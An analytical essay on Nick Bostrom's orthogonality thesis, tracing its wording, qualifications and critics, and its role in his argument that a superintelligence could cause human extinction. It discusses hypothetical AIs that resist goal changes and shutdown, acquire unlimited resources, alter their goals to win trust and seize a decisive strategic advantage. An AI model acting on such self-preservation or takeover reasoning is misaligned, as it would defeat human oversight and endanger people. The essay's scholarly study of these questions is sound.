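# Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis: its wording, its qualifications and its place in his case for AI risk

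## The thesis as first stated in 2012

The orthogonality thesis holds, roughly, that almost any degree of intelligence could exist alongside almost any ultimate aim, so a brilliant machine might care about nothing except paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defended the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, a 2012 paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*. His underlying question was practical: if people one day build a machine far more intelligent than themselves, what will it want, and can anyone tell beforehand?

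Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An intelligent agent in this sense finds effective ways to get what it wants, whether or not its wants are sensible or good. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives the example of money, which people want for what it buys. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, gives another example in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), a defence of the thesis. Someone with a gun to their head has the final goal of not getting shot, and adopts whatever the gunman orders as instrumental goals, without becoming any more or less intelligent.

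### Before the thesis had a name

Bostrom had set out most of the idea nine years earlier, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. So far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence, he wrote, such a machine would do it better than people do, but its original motivations would be up to its designers. A machine could therefore be skilled at moral thinking without wanting to act morally, much as a historian can know what the Aztecs held sacred without sharing their beliefs.

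That paper describes the paperclip machine, a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. It also describes a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to revolt. Bostrom needed both examples because he wanted designers to give the first superintelligence a philanthropic goal, and they would not have that choice if high intelligence forced one particular set of motives on a machine. He also thought a machine that began friendly would not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness, for the same reason that a true friend does not try to become your enemy.

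Bostrom's 2003 paper cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* discussed how AI and human psychology are likely to differ. In a 2006 draft of a chapter published in 2008 as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky warned more generally that people predict others by imagining themselves in their place, which works because human minds are alike, and that they keep doing this when the other mind is nothing like ours. He cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil in which participants heard stories about a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When they retold the stories or answered questions about them, they still treated the computer in strongly humanlike ways, though less so than a group that heard the same stories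 about God.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is the bug-eyed monster on old science fiction covers, carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Asked why a giant insect would find her attractive, the illustrator might answer that an advanced alien would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. Yudkowsky replies that an alien who likes hard exoskeletons has no reason to want that change. The exchange is relevant to later debate because a common objection to the paperclip machine is similar. People say that anything so clever would see that paperclips are pointless and pick a better goal, which assumes that the machine already cares about some standard by which paperclips are pointless.

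This removes a bad reason to expect machines to have human motives, but it does not yet show that other motives are possible at every level of intelligence.

### From the space of minds to a graph

The 2012 paper opens, in section 1.1, with an imagined space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because people judge such differences by comparison with other people. Someone who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell which was whose.

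Bostrom borrows the example of the bug-eyed monster and argues that an AI's goals could be even less like ours than an alien's. An alien would be a product of evolution, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, temperature, injury or its offspring, or, in a social species, about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. He writes that one can easily conceive of an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay (an island in the Philippines), to calculate digits of pi for ever, or to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe that it can affect.

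The size of the space of possible minds proves less than it may seem to. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki article that he edits with others, Yudkowsky considers the argument from size weighty but "exceptionally generic". If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, and any statement of the form "some mind has property P" has that many chances to be true. Since this applies to any property, the argument makes it less reasonable to generalize from humans but gives no reason that concerns goals in particular.

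Section 1.2 gives such a reason in one sentence: intelligent search for the best plans can serve any goal. Bostrom does not elaborate, but a thought experiment in Yudkowsky's article helps. Suppose aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip. People would ask how many paperclips a given plan would yield, and which plan would yield the most. These are factual questions, and answering them takes no special kind of mind. The answers would be the same if nobody were paying and the planner simply wanted paperclips. So the ability to find the answers does not seem to depend on why someone is asking.

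Bostrom then describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible artificial agent, apart from some weak constraints. The picture is loose, since goals have no natural order and the goal axis is really a long list of labels. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), the philosopher John Danaher observed that "orthogonal" describes lines at right angles in geometry, but properties that can vary independently in statistics and computing. He thinks Bostrom needs the second sense. Danaher's reading is right but incomplete, because the word also covers properties that do vary independently, which is a different claim.

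### The wording

Bostrom states the thesis formally in two sentences. He first writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...". He then restates this more cautiously, writing that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more ...". It is fairer to hold him to the restatement, because it adds several hedges to the unqualified "freely vary".

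The phrase "more or less" appears twice in the thesis, once for the level of intelligence and once for the final goal. It allows for awkward cases, such as a very unintelligent system with a very complicated goal, or a highly intelligent system that urgently wants to become unintelligent. It does not exclude any goal for being wicked or silly.

The qualification "in principle" matters more, because it limits the thesis to what is logically possible. A footnote explains that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that it does not follow that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of human beings, "even if we knew how to construct the intelligence part". Written out, the thesis is that for nearly every level of intelligence *i* and nearly every final goal *g*, at least one possible agent has both. *Core Safety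 Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a paper on machines that accept correction and shutdown, calls this a "logical-existence claim" and adds that it offers little direct guidance on which goals remain feasible under realistic safety constraints.

Because "possible" can mean more than one thing, Armstrong considers separately whether an agent could exist in theory, whether it could exist in the physical world, and whether people could build it. An agent might involve no contradiction, for example, and yet need more computing power than the universe holds. He also points out that the thesis mainly requires showing that highly intelligent agents could exist with any given goal, since one can always make an agent stupider to cover the lower levels of intelligence.

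A claim about what is possible can still be useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes from the thesis that skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal, including human welfare. One counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, so if a superintelligence that cares only about pi could exist, superintelligence does not ensure benevolence, however rare such machines might be.

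Danaher complained that Bostrom gives no formal argument for the thesis and mostly defends it against objections, hoping it will seem more plausible for having survived them. This is nearly fair, since the rest of section 1.2 mostly replies to philosophers who think that moral belief or full rationality would constrain an agent's goals. The only positive argument is the one sentence about planning, which relies on unstated assumptions.

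### An illustration: one planner, two goals

The following machine is invented for the purpose. A program controls a small robot on a beach. Each morning it lists the plans open to it, forecasts the result of each, gives each forecast a score, and carries out the plan with the highest score. In symbols, it picks the plan π that makes *U*(*f*(π)) largest, where *f* is the forecast and *U* the scoring rule. On a particular morning the forecasts are these:

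| Plan | Pieces of litter collected | Grains of sand counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep along the tide line | 90 | 2,000 |
| Stay put and photograph one patch | 0 | 50,000 |
| Recharge at noon, then sweep the whole beach | 140 | 1,000 |

If *U* is the number of pieces of litter, the robot recharges at noon and sweeps the beach. If an engineer replaces *U* with the number of grains counted, the robot stays put and takes photographs. Its list of plans, its forecasts and its search are unchanged, so in Bostrom's sense it is as intelligent as before, although its final goal is entirely different.

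The swap is easy because *U* is a separate part. Armstrong likewise says the thesis would be trivially true for an AI built around an explicit utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), since one could substitute any function one liked. He then sets that case aside because neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no clear, separate utility function. Even some designs with an explicit goal slot accept only certain kinds of goals. Yudkowsky mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can pursue only goals defined over its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to give it a goal about diamonds in the outside world.

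The table also assumes, less obviously, that the robot's forecasts already include a column for sand. If the robot had learned about the beach only by collecting litter, it might have no idea how many grains a photograph captures, and the new scoring rule would have no sand forecasts to score. The robot would then perform badly under the new *U* for a while. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a similar objection, faulting the thesis for assuming an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence already includes values.

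That is plausible as an account of how animals got their minds, and it may also apply to machines that acquire their skills and goals in the same process. It is weaker as an objection to the thesis itself. "There exists a possible agent" does not mean that every agent can exchange its goal for another, and Yudkowsky states explicitly in his article that the claim is about the whole space of possible designs. To refute it, the objector would have to show that no possible design combines great skill with, say, an interest in sand.

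Armstrong has a further argument for cases where nobody can find the goal inside the machine. He imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, attached to a much simpler system whose goal is *g*. The simple system queries the oracle about each option and chooses whichever best promotes *g*, so the pair behaves as a superintelligence with goal *g*. Anyone who rejects the thesis must then hold that such an oracle is impossible, or that it would fail when consulted by a system with the wrong sort of goal. A critic who thinks that deep understanding cannot be separated from values may accept that the oracle is impossible, but this is a strong claim, since every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

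### An illustration: a grid of a thousand cells

Another invented case is a grid with 10 levels of intelligence and 100 final goals, which makes 1,000 cells. If at least one agent is possible in each of 990 cells, and the remaining 10 are odd exceptions of the sort that "more or less" allows for, then the orthogonality thesis is true on this grid.

Now suppose builders make 10,000 systems. They make 3,300 at level 3 whose goal is to sort mail, 3,300 at level 6 whose goal is to drive trucks safely, and 3,300 at level 9 whose goal is to help people with paperwork. The other 100 are hobby projects with assorted other goals, ten at each level. Someone who guesses that a system's goal is to help with paperwork, without knowing its level of intelligence, has a 33% chance of being right. If they learn that it is at level 9, the chance rises to 3,300 in 3,310, or about 99.7%. Intelligence is an excellent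 guide to goals in this example, but what the builders made has no effect on whether the thesis is true.

Statistical independence would require that knowing a system's intelligence level never change the probability that it has a given goal: P(*g* | *i*) = P(*g*) for every *i* and *g*. That is a claim about an actual population or a probability distribution over agents, and the thesis specifies neither. Statistical independence doesn't imply the thesis either. Suppose that no agent at level 10 could want anything but justice, which would make the thesis false at the level that matters most. If builders stopped at level 9 and assigned goals at random, intelligence and goals would still be statistically independent among the systems they built.

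*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the thesis as a theoretical possibility but then reason as if intelligence and motivation were almost unrelated, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom's wording makes this shift somewhat easier, because in section 1.3 he refers to "the independence of intelligence and final goals", which, read alone, sounds like a claim of statistical independence.

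The rest of that section rules out reading the thesis as a statistical claim about real systems. Bostrom lists ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. One is to find out what goals its designers intended, provided they are competent enough to build them in. Another applies to a machine copied from a human brain, which might inherit the original's motives. Either process would concentrate real systems in some combinations of intelligence and goals and leave most combinations empty. Armstrong similarly expects designers to aim at "a narrow target in the space of goals".

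Bostrom also thinks some combinations of intelligence and goal are easier to build than others. He writes that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with humanlike values, and he adds in his conclusion that a machine devoted to the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. He doesn't argue for either claim where he makes it, and neither follows from the thesis, since every combination could be possible even if benevolent AIs were the easiest to build.

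## The qualifications and the dispute over moral motivation

Bostrom himself allows exceptions to his claim that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible. He attaches three constraints, which he calls weak, to his graph of these combinations. They concern what a mind needs to have a goal and keep it, regardless of the goal's moral worth.

### Memory, integration and the wish to be stupid

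A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex goals, because complex goals take up memory. A thermostat could not want a fair tax system, for example, because it has nowhere to store a description of one. Bostrom adds that a goal may need to be connected to an agent's decisions before it counts as the agent's goal. If someone saved a note about counting sand on the litter robot's disk, but the program that scores the robot's plans never read the note, the robot would not want to count sand. Making the connection takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Finally, an intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

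The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon objects in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) that these constraints are strong. Cannon argues that limited memory and processing power rule out innumerable goals that an agent could not comprehend, and that logic and physics rule out innumerable others that undermine themselves. Cannon concludes that these exceptions remove "indefinitely large swaths" of the graph and defeat Bostrom's basic point.

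Cannon is right as a matter of counting. A system with *n* bits of storage for its goal can distinguish at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> goals, and there are infinitely many longer ones, so even a superintelligence could hold almost none of the goals that one could in theory describe. But the constraint looks much weaker for a particular goal. If a goal takes 1,000 bits to write down, lack of memory excludes only agents with fewer than 1,000 bits to spare for it. Making paperclips is a simple goal, so the constraint does not rule out a superintelligence that has it. Cannon accepts a modified version of the thesis, on which final goals can vary much more than our experience of people and animals suggests, and this version is enough to support most of Bostrom's warnings.

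Armstrong is blunter than Cannon and writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who want it to be. It is hard to see how an agent with such a goal would have become intelligent. Other goals are too big. An agent could not function as an intelligent being if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. Armstrong excludes both kinds from the version he defends. The exclusions matter little, since hardly anyone worries about a machine with goals like these.

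Unlike the other qualifications, the footnote about logical possibility rules out no combination of intelligence and goal on the graph. It leaves open how to give a machine a chosen goal, which Bostrom calls the value-loading problem. This qualification matters most in practice, because without it readers could take the thesis to mean that designers will be able to give a machine any goal they like.

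### Agents with a reason to change their goals

A mind may give up its goal even if it wants nothing as odd as stupidity. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an AI among other powerful agents could often serve its current goal better by changing what it wants.

One of their examples involves a promise, illustrated here with invented numbers. An AI that cares only about paperclips can make 100 of them if Alice cooperates and 20 if she doesn't. It promises her a reward that would use up ten paperclips' worth of wire. Once she had cooperated, giving her the reward would only waste wire, so the AI would break its promise. Alice foresees this and refuses, and the AI makes 20 paperclips. Now suppose the AI first rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 paperclips, and lets Alice inspect the result.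 She cooperates, the AI gives her the reward, and it ends up with 90 paperclips.

Pretending to have the new goal would not have been enough, because Alice is responding to what she can see of the AI's motives, and an AI that still cared only about paperclips would cheat when the time came. For this reason Miller and colleagues expect such changes mainly where other agents can at least partly observe an AI's utility function and where the AI cares how they treat it. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change. An AI with a few powerful rivals would probably make some changes, and which ones would depend on how well it understood game theory, and therefore on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues also raise the possibility that, if competition were so fierce that a slight disadvantage was fatal, AIs would abandon nearly all of their original goals and converge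 on a single one suited to survival.

The paper distinguishes a strong orthogonality thesis, on which nearly any level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal in every environment, from a weak one, on which each such pair is compatible in at least one environment. It claims counterexamples only to the strong thesis. Bostrom's phrase "in principle" seems to commit him only to the weak one, and his 2012 paper already describes agents that change their own final goals. They might do so, for instance, to make commitments that others can trust, or because storing part of a goal takes more resources than that part is likely to be worth.

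Miller and colleagues greatly widen an exception that Bostrom had already made. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that a machine will keep its first goal forever. But it is no reason to feel safer, because an AI with nothing to fear from people has no reason of this kind to adopt goals that people would like. Miller and colleagues say that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about risk.

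### What the thesis takes from Hume

Bostrom writes that the thesis "does not presuppose" David Hume's theory of motivation, although people often mistakenly think it does. On Hume's theory, beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, and some desire is also needed. This would help Bostrom answer an opponent, who might argue that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs and that these beliefs bring certain motives. If Hume is right, the beliefs would not be enough to bring the motives. But Bostrom also describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

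One way the orthogonality thesis could hold even if some beliefs motivate by themselves is that an agent might have other desires strong enough to prevail. Even if believing an act to be cruel always gives an agent some motive to avoid it, an agent that wanted paperclips badly enough might do it anyway. A follower of Hume may reply that this hardly departs from Hume's view, since a belief provides little motivation if some desire can always outweigh it. An opponent of the thesis may doubt that any desire could outweigh a full understanding of morality. The argument therefore needs a limit on how strongly beliefs can motivate, which Bostrom assumes and does not defend.

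Another possibility is that a machine might be superb at predicting and planning without ever forming the motivating beliefs. An assessment in *Superintelligence 9*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, describes this as hard to refute, because Bostrom only has to claim that a superintelligence might lack true beliefs in the domains where we would like it to have them, not that it would lack them in general.

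Bostrom also suggests that someone might build a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. The same assessment finds this hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as corresponding. This seems the weakest of his three suggestions, because he defines intelligence partly as skill at prediction, and a system's predictions already look much like beliefs. Still, he needs only one of the three to work.

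### Intelligence without rationality

Bostrom writes about "intelligence" rather than "rationality" because some philosophers think a rational person must also want sensible things. His example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except those he will have on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

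Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because his argument requires only that the man need not be unintelligent. The man may forecast his week accurately and very skilfully arrange for all the pain to fall on Tuesday.

*The Domain of Orthogonality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that if the man's goal is to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, he is a terrible planner. That is true, but it isn't his goal when he makes his plans. A stronger objection is that he works against himself. On Monday he would pay a dentist to move a painful operation to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to move it again, so a cunning dentist could charge him twice for every appointment. One could call this a failure of planning. Bostrom's paper suggests an answer. He argues that an agent whose incoherent beliefs a clever bookmaker could exploit has little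 reason to put them in order if it doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker. Much the same could be true of the man if he doesn't expect to meet such a dentist.

### If moral truths could motivate

The most serious philosophical objection assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a good enough mind can discover them, and that whoever discovers them is moved to act on them. A superintelligence making paperclips would then discover these truths and act on them, so it would stop making paperclips unless morality favoured doing so.

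In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Olle Häggström discussed four lines of criticism of Bostrom's two theses and of similar work by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, including one based on moral realism. He judged the criticisms "far from conclusive". He set out the moral objection again in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), and called the combination of views it requires the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of the objection, though Dung presents it as Häggström's own.

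Moral realism is the view that objective moral truths exist. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines moral internalism as the view that there is a necessary link between sincerely judging an act to be wrong and having "at least a minimal motivation" not to do it. Externalists deny that the link is necessary. Even if internalism is true, other motivations can outweigh a minimal one. An AI with a faint wish to spare people and an enormous wish for paperclips would still make paperclips. Häggström therefore needs a stronger claim than ordinary internalism, which is that knowing the true morality compels any sufficiently intelligent agent to act on it.

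The views behind the objection have substantial support among metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality). Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. They were more evenly divided on motivation, with 41.18% for internalism and 44.80% for externalism.

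But the objection depends on both realism and internalism, and these figures do not show how many people hold both. If the same people answered both questions, the share who hold both could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. It would be about 27% if the two opinions were unrelated, and lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to be externalists. A survey cannot settle the matter, but this one does show that Bostrom would be unwise to rest his thesis on the assumption that realism is false.

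Bostrom grants, for the sake of argument, that there are moral facts which any fully rational agent would understand, and that anyone who fully understands them must be motivated by them. He argues that the thesis could still hold if an agent could be flawless at means-ends reasoning while lacking some other part of rationality, or a faculty needed to understand the moral facts fully.

*The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that this concedes more than Bostrom admits. To turn the world into paperclips, a machine would have to outwit people trying to stop it, and so to predict their behaviour. Because that behaviour depends on their morals, the machine would have to learn about morality, and if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, it would lose interest in its plan. The post acknowledges some gaps in this argument. For instance, implicit knowledge of moral truths might not motivate, or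 a machine might be too powerful to need to predict anyone.

A more basic gap in the argument is that a machine that knows people think massacres are wrong can predict they will resist one without knowing whether they are right, just as Bostrom's historian need not agree with the Aztecs about what is sacred. The argument works only if learning what people believe about morality also means learning which of those beliefs are true.

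Dung's reply is more ambitious because he is willing to assume a strong form of internalism. Like Bostrom in 2003, he holds that a machine could excel at moral reasoning without caring about morality. Dung then considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well and feel no inclination to act on it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist, even among professors of moral philosophy, but they deny that an amoralist who says "killing is wrong" is making a sincere moral judgement. On their view, he may only be reporting what others call wrong, or may not have really mastered the word.

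According to Dung, internalism limits what we may call a moral judgement, but not what an agent might do. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist could conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, a conclusion Dung calls "not comforting."

This is convincing against internalism as a claim about concepts. But *Meta-ethics and AI* allows that the necessary link may be "conceptual or metaphysical", and someone who takes it to be metaphysical can say that really grasping a moral truth produces a motive, whatever words we use, and insist that a superintelligence must really grasp it. The dispute is then about what "knowing" morality involves. If it only means giving correct answers, a skilled planner could probably do it, but the example of the amoralist suggests that such knowledge need not motivate. If it means something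 richer that always brings motivation, it is unclear whether skill at prediction and planning would provide it. The objection works only if a single sense of "know" makes it plausible both that a superintelligence would know morality and that this knowledge would motivate it, and nobody has shown that there is one.

One could object that a mind without this richer knowledge is not a superintelligence, since a superintelligence by definition surpasses us in nearly every field, including ethics. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) make the related objection that the standard argument for AI risk uses two notions of intelligence. But the machine would be just as able to out-plan us if we didn't call it a superintelligence.

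Another common reply to the moral objection is that an AI that wants paperclips would judge any proposed new goal by how many paperclips it would yield, so it would nearly always keep the old one. Häggström used this argument when the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never simply been to make paperclips. He later admitted "a bit of circularity" in this. The answer assumes what the objection denies, that a highly intelligent agent can have a fixed goal that moral insight doesn't affect. Dung uses similar reasoning but states openly that it holds if a system can be motivated only by what serves its existing goals.

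The dispute was still going on in late 2026. The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks that if moral realism is true, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will arrive at the same values, much as they would accept the same mathematical proof. She also stresses that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to meet it, since we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. Yet she says that an AI which is a genuine moral agent will follow the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. The last two claims are hard to reconcile, because if moral agents are free to do wrong, as she says, such an AI could recognise what it ought to do and not do it.

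Even a superintelligence that followed the true morality might not be good for us. Häggström points out that if the true morality required maximising pleasure, the machine would have reason to replace human brains with something that produced more pleasure per kilogram. He recommends giving the Tall Order some probability between zero and one, which lowers the estimated risk from AI without removing it.

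### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Armstrong sets aside moral realism, saying that philosophers disagree about what it means and that no experiment can currently settle the matter. He wants to know what motives people could actually code into an AI. He argues in three steps for the thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex to be feasible and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

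Armstrong starts with agents that could exist in theory. AIXI, an idealised agent that needs unlimited computing power, will pursue whatever reward signal it receives, so it can have any measurable goal. No such agent could run in our universe, but he imagines asking one to design a machine that could, and that would pursue some goal *g*. If the design would work, the machine is possible, even though its designer is not. This doesn't quite prove the point, since someone could insist that the designer would fail. But they would also have to say that a human society with strong motivation, huge resources and a million years to work on the problem would fail.

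Armstrong next considers AI at about the human level. People have had a very wide range of goals, and his examples of such people include religious saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". He argues that if we can build human-level AI, we could presumably give it any goal that a person has ever had, if necessary by copying that person's brain. We could then push the goal further with rewards, or build an agent whose only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans.

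Armstrong turns last to superintelligence, where he thinks the thesis is most vulnerable. Some process has to produce the machine, and that process might be unable to give it certain goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raises a similar worry about language models, which learn knowledge and values from the same human texts. Armstrong distinguishes two claims his opponents might make. "Convergence" means that every superintelligence we could design would end up with one of a few goals, and "incompleteness" means only that large categories of goals are out of reach.

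He finds convergence very unlikely, because it would have to happen even when capable designers with bad intentions knew about it and tried to stop their machine from becoming moral. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

A firm believer in the Tall Order could accept all this and still say that the bad designers would fail, because their machine would discover morality and be motivated by it. Armstrong cannot answer this objection without entering a debate he has set aside. He also concedes that his argument is weaker against incompleteness, which would be enough to refute the thesis for the machines people could build. For those machines, he says his arguments make the thesis more likely but do not prove it, and he falls back on the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint"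 on an agent's final goals.

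## The 2014 book and the argument for catastrophe

Bostrom (2014) reused most of his 2012 paper as chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* and kept the paper's title, "The superintelligent will". Many paragraphs are almost identical. A few changes affect how strong the thesis sounds, and one adds a prediction about real machines.

### The paper and the book compared

| Passage | Paper (2012) | Book (2014) |
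|---|---|---|
| Opening summary | Intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes" | They are "independent variables" (p. 105) |
| Formal definition | Two sentences, the first ending "can freely vary" | One sentence, without the axes or "freely vary" (p. 107) |
| Exceptions | "some weak constraints" | "Some qualifications could be added" (p. 107) |
| Hume, Parfit and moral facts | Main text | Endnotes 3 to 5 (pp. 279-280) |
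| A superintelligence that values only the digits of pi | "probably technically easier" to build than a benevolent one | "in fact technically a lot easier" (p. 116) |
| Goal of the first superintelligence | No prediction | Without special effort, perhaps a "random or reductionistic final goal" (p. 116) |

The new definition is better than the old one because it no longer opens with a sweeping sentence that the next one corrects. Bostrom now mentions the axes only in the paragraph before it, where he describes his graph. The summary on page 105 is looser. It mentions "some caveats" but drops "more or less", and it uses "independent variables", a term from statistics. Someone who read only the summary could mistake the thesis for a claim of statistical independence.

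Bostrom lists the same exceptions as before without calling them weak. He is a little more impatient with them, changing his 2012 statement that they "should not" obscure the main idea to "must not be allowed to" in 2014. The main text now covers the questions raised by Hume and Parfit in only two parenthetical sentences. He expects the thesis to seem more credible once people see that it is narrower than the old philosophical positions it resembles.

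Footnote 4 of the paper warns that a possible combination of intelligence and goal may still be hard to build. The notes to this passage in the book contain no similar warning, so someone who reads only the definition and its notes will miss it. Bostrom had not changed his mind, since he devotes chapter 12 (from page 185) to the problem of loading values into a machine.

### The claim about default goals

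The most important change is that Bostrom explains, on page 107 of the book, why simple goals are easier to build. In the paper he only asserted that they are. It is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a machine has calculated and stored, and very hard to write one that reliably measures human flourishing or global justice. A meaningless goal is therefore easier for people to code and, he adds, easier for an AI to learn. A programmer in a hurry who wanted an impressive display of intelligence, and didn't much care what the machine did, would choose such a goal.

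On page 116 Bostrom concludes that, "absent a special effort", the first superintelligence may have such a goal. This is a claim about what people are likely to build, and the orthogonality thesis does not imply it.

Bostrom's reason supports only part of the claim. It favours goals that are short to write down, but a goal picked at random from all possible goals would usually be long and complicated, so "random" needs a separate argument. The reason also assumes that somebody writes the goal as code, and it may be much weaker for a machine that acquires its goals from human examples. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic". Its objection to separating intelligence from values is stronger against the prediction about the first superintelligence than against the thesis itself, because the prediction depends on how machines actually acquire their goals.

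Few projects would spend a fortune on a machine that only calculates pi, but Bostrom argues that projects with worthwhile aims are also at risk, from what he calls "perverse instantiation" (pp. 120-121). A machine with the final goal "Make us smile" might paralyse people's facial muscles into permanent smiles. It might understand that the programmers didn't mean this, but their intention would matter to it only as a means to its goal. This argument makes the danger depend less on careless programmers, though it still assumes that the machine's final goal is a short formula which it follows literally.

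### Instrumental convergence and its limits

A strange final goal is not necessarily dangerous. Bostrom argues from strangeness to danger using the instrumental convergence thesis, which he states on page 109. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so a broad spectrum of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He credits Omohundro with the idea but avoids his word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. His example is the tax return, which nobody has a drive to fill out, although doing so helps people avoid trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals.

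He gives five examples on pages 109 to 114, and the pi machine illustrates all of them. It will calculate more digits if it continues to exist (self-preservation), if nobody changes its goal (goal-content integrity), if it becomes a better thinker (cognitive enhancement), if it has faster computers (technological perfection), and if it has more matter and energy to build them from (resource acquisition).

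Each example has exceptions. A program that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy, and an AI might accept shutdown if it expected the programmers to build a successor with a similar goal. Agents sometimes do better by changing their goals, for instance to win the trust of others. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Better technology also has costs, and whether it is worth having depends on whose goals one considers. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms, for example, may have had good reasons.

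Resource acquisition is the example that threatens people most directly. Bostrom argues that, with mature technology, even a machine with no rivals and no social ambitions could use almost any amount of resources to think faster, keep backups or build defences. Once it could make space probes that copy themselves, a single successful launch might bring a large part of the observable universe within reach. A limited goal may not prevent this. In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really were 32, and it would keep checking as long as it had nothing better to do and using the resources didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

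But Bostrom doesn't say that every agent will seek unlimited resources. An agent may find the effort wasteful if it has no easy way to acquire them, or if its rivals have already taken everything. He also admits that nobody fully understands how a superintelligence's reasons for acquiring resources change if it suspects that other superintelligences exist. The case for unlimited acquisition is therefore strongest for a singleton, a single agent at the top of the world order that faces no serious opposition.

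### The argument of chapter 8

Chapter 8 has a question for its title, "Is the default outcome doom?" On pages 115 and 116 Bostrom argues roughly as follows:

1. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate the world. It could then form a singleton, and its goals would shape the future.
2. Because of the orthogonality thesis, nobody can simply assume that it would share the values that people associate with wisdom, such as concern for others. Without a special effort, it may have a random or reductionistic final goal.
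3. Because of the instrumental convergence thesis, a machine with such a goal would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats. People might be threats, and they certainly consist of useful atoms.
4. Therefore, the outcome could easily be that humanity quickly becomes extinct.

First-mover advantage explains how one machine could do so much harm, because a weak machine with a terrible goal is easy to control. Bostrom thinks one project will probably get a decisive lead if the rise to superintelligence is fast or moderately fast (p. 104), so this premise depends on a forecast about speed. Instrumental convergence explains why a machine would harm people it has no wish to hurt.

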